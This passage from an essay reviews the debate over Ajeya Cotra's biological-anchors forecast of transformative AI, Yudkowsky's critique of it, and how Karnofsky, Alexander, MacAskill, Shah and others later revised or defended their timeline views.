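The comparison with the economist is unfair in one respect. Economists have long records of growth, so they can tell that a standard deviation of about one percentage point is reasonable. Cotra had no such record for the computation needed to build transformative AI, so a very wide range was appropriate. She also included the evolution anchor as an amount of computation that would very probably be enough, and a generous estimate can do that without describing how anyone will build AI. The rebuttal is stronger as a warning about judgement, because somebody who accepts one poorly grounded anchor may have accepted others. To discredit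 the median, a critic still has to show that the brain-sized network is a bad guide.

The rebuttal's conclusion is that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct, and that Yudkowsky's was much better. A commenter supported this with a story about a retired engineer who repairs a machine by making one chalk mark, then charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. In this analogy, a 169-page report is only the $5 chalk mark. The principle is sound, but nobody can apply it yet because, as the blogger titotal pointed out in December, neither AGI nor the predicted ruin has happened. Barnett still thought a median of about 2050 was reasonable for the explosive growth in Cotra's definition, and his own median was about 2045.

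### Whose opinion changed

Karnofsky's change of mind is the easiest to document. In 2021 he gave transformative AI about a 50 per cent chance by 2060. By December 2025 he gave it a more than 50 per cent chance by about 2031. He accepted that his old view might count as a bad forecast, depending on how foreseeable the change had been, and said Kokotajlo had been more correct than he was in an earlier exchange. He did not give Yudkowsky similar credit, because he had found Yudkowsky's statements about dates vague and hard to interpret. He had not changed his opinion of the foundation's decisions.

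In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander was most impressed by Yudkowsky's doubts about the method and least by his claim that AI would come early. Four years later he thought the method had held up well and that Yudkowsky had been right that its forecast was too late. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he allows for dates after 2045 mainly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". He also says computing power may run short from about 2028, which could slow progress more than he expects if better algorithms depend on having more computers.

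MacAskill wrote that his 2017 views on timelines had been wrong. A less prominent commenter in the December thread, who had once thought well of Open Philanthropy but had become more sceptical, was now inclined to think that Yudkowsky's criticism of the report had been right. However, they thought it harsh to blame the foundation for sponsoring the work. Cotra had argued against putting much probability on dates after 2100 when many effective altruists were doing so, and she had revised her own date within two years.

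Shah mostly restated his earlier position. He blamed the report's late dates on its lack of the feedback loop that Davidson later added, and he still found Yudkowsky's essay unconvincing.

Yudkowsky also stood by his essay, calling it "clearly correct in retrospect" and saying it had had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy, as he had predicted. He may be right about its effect. Karnofsky answered the essay, but Cotra did not include Yudkowsky among the people she credited with helping her rethink her forecast in 2022.
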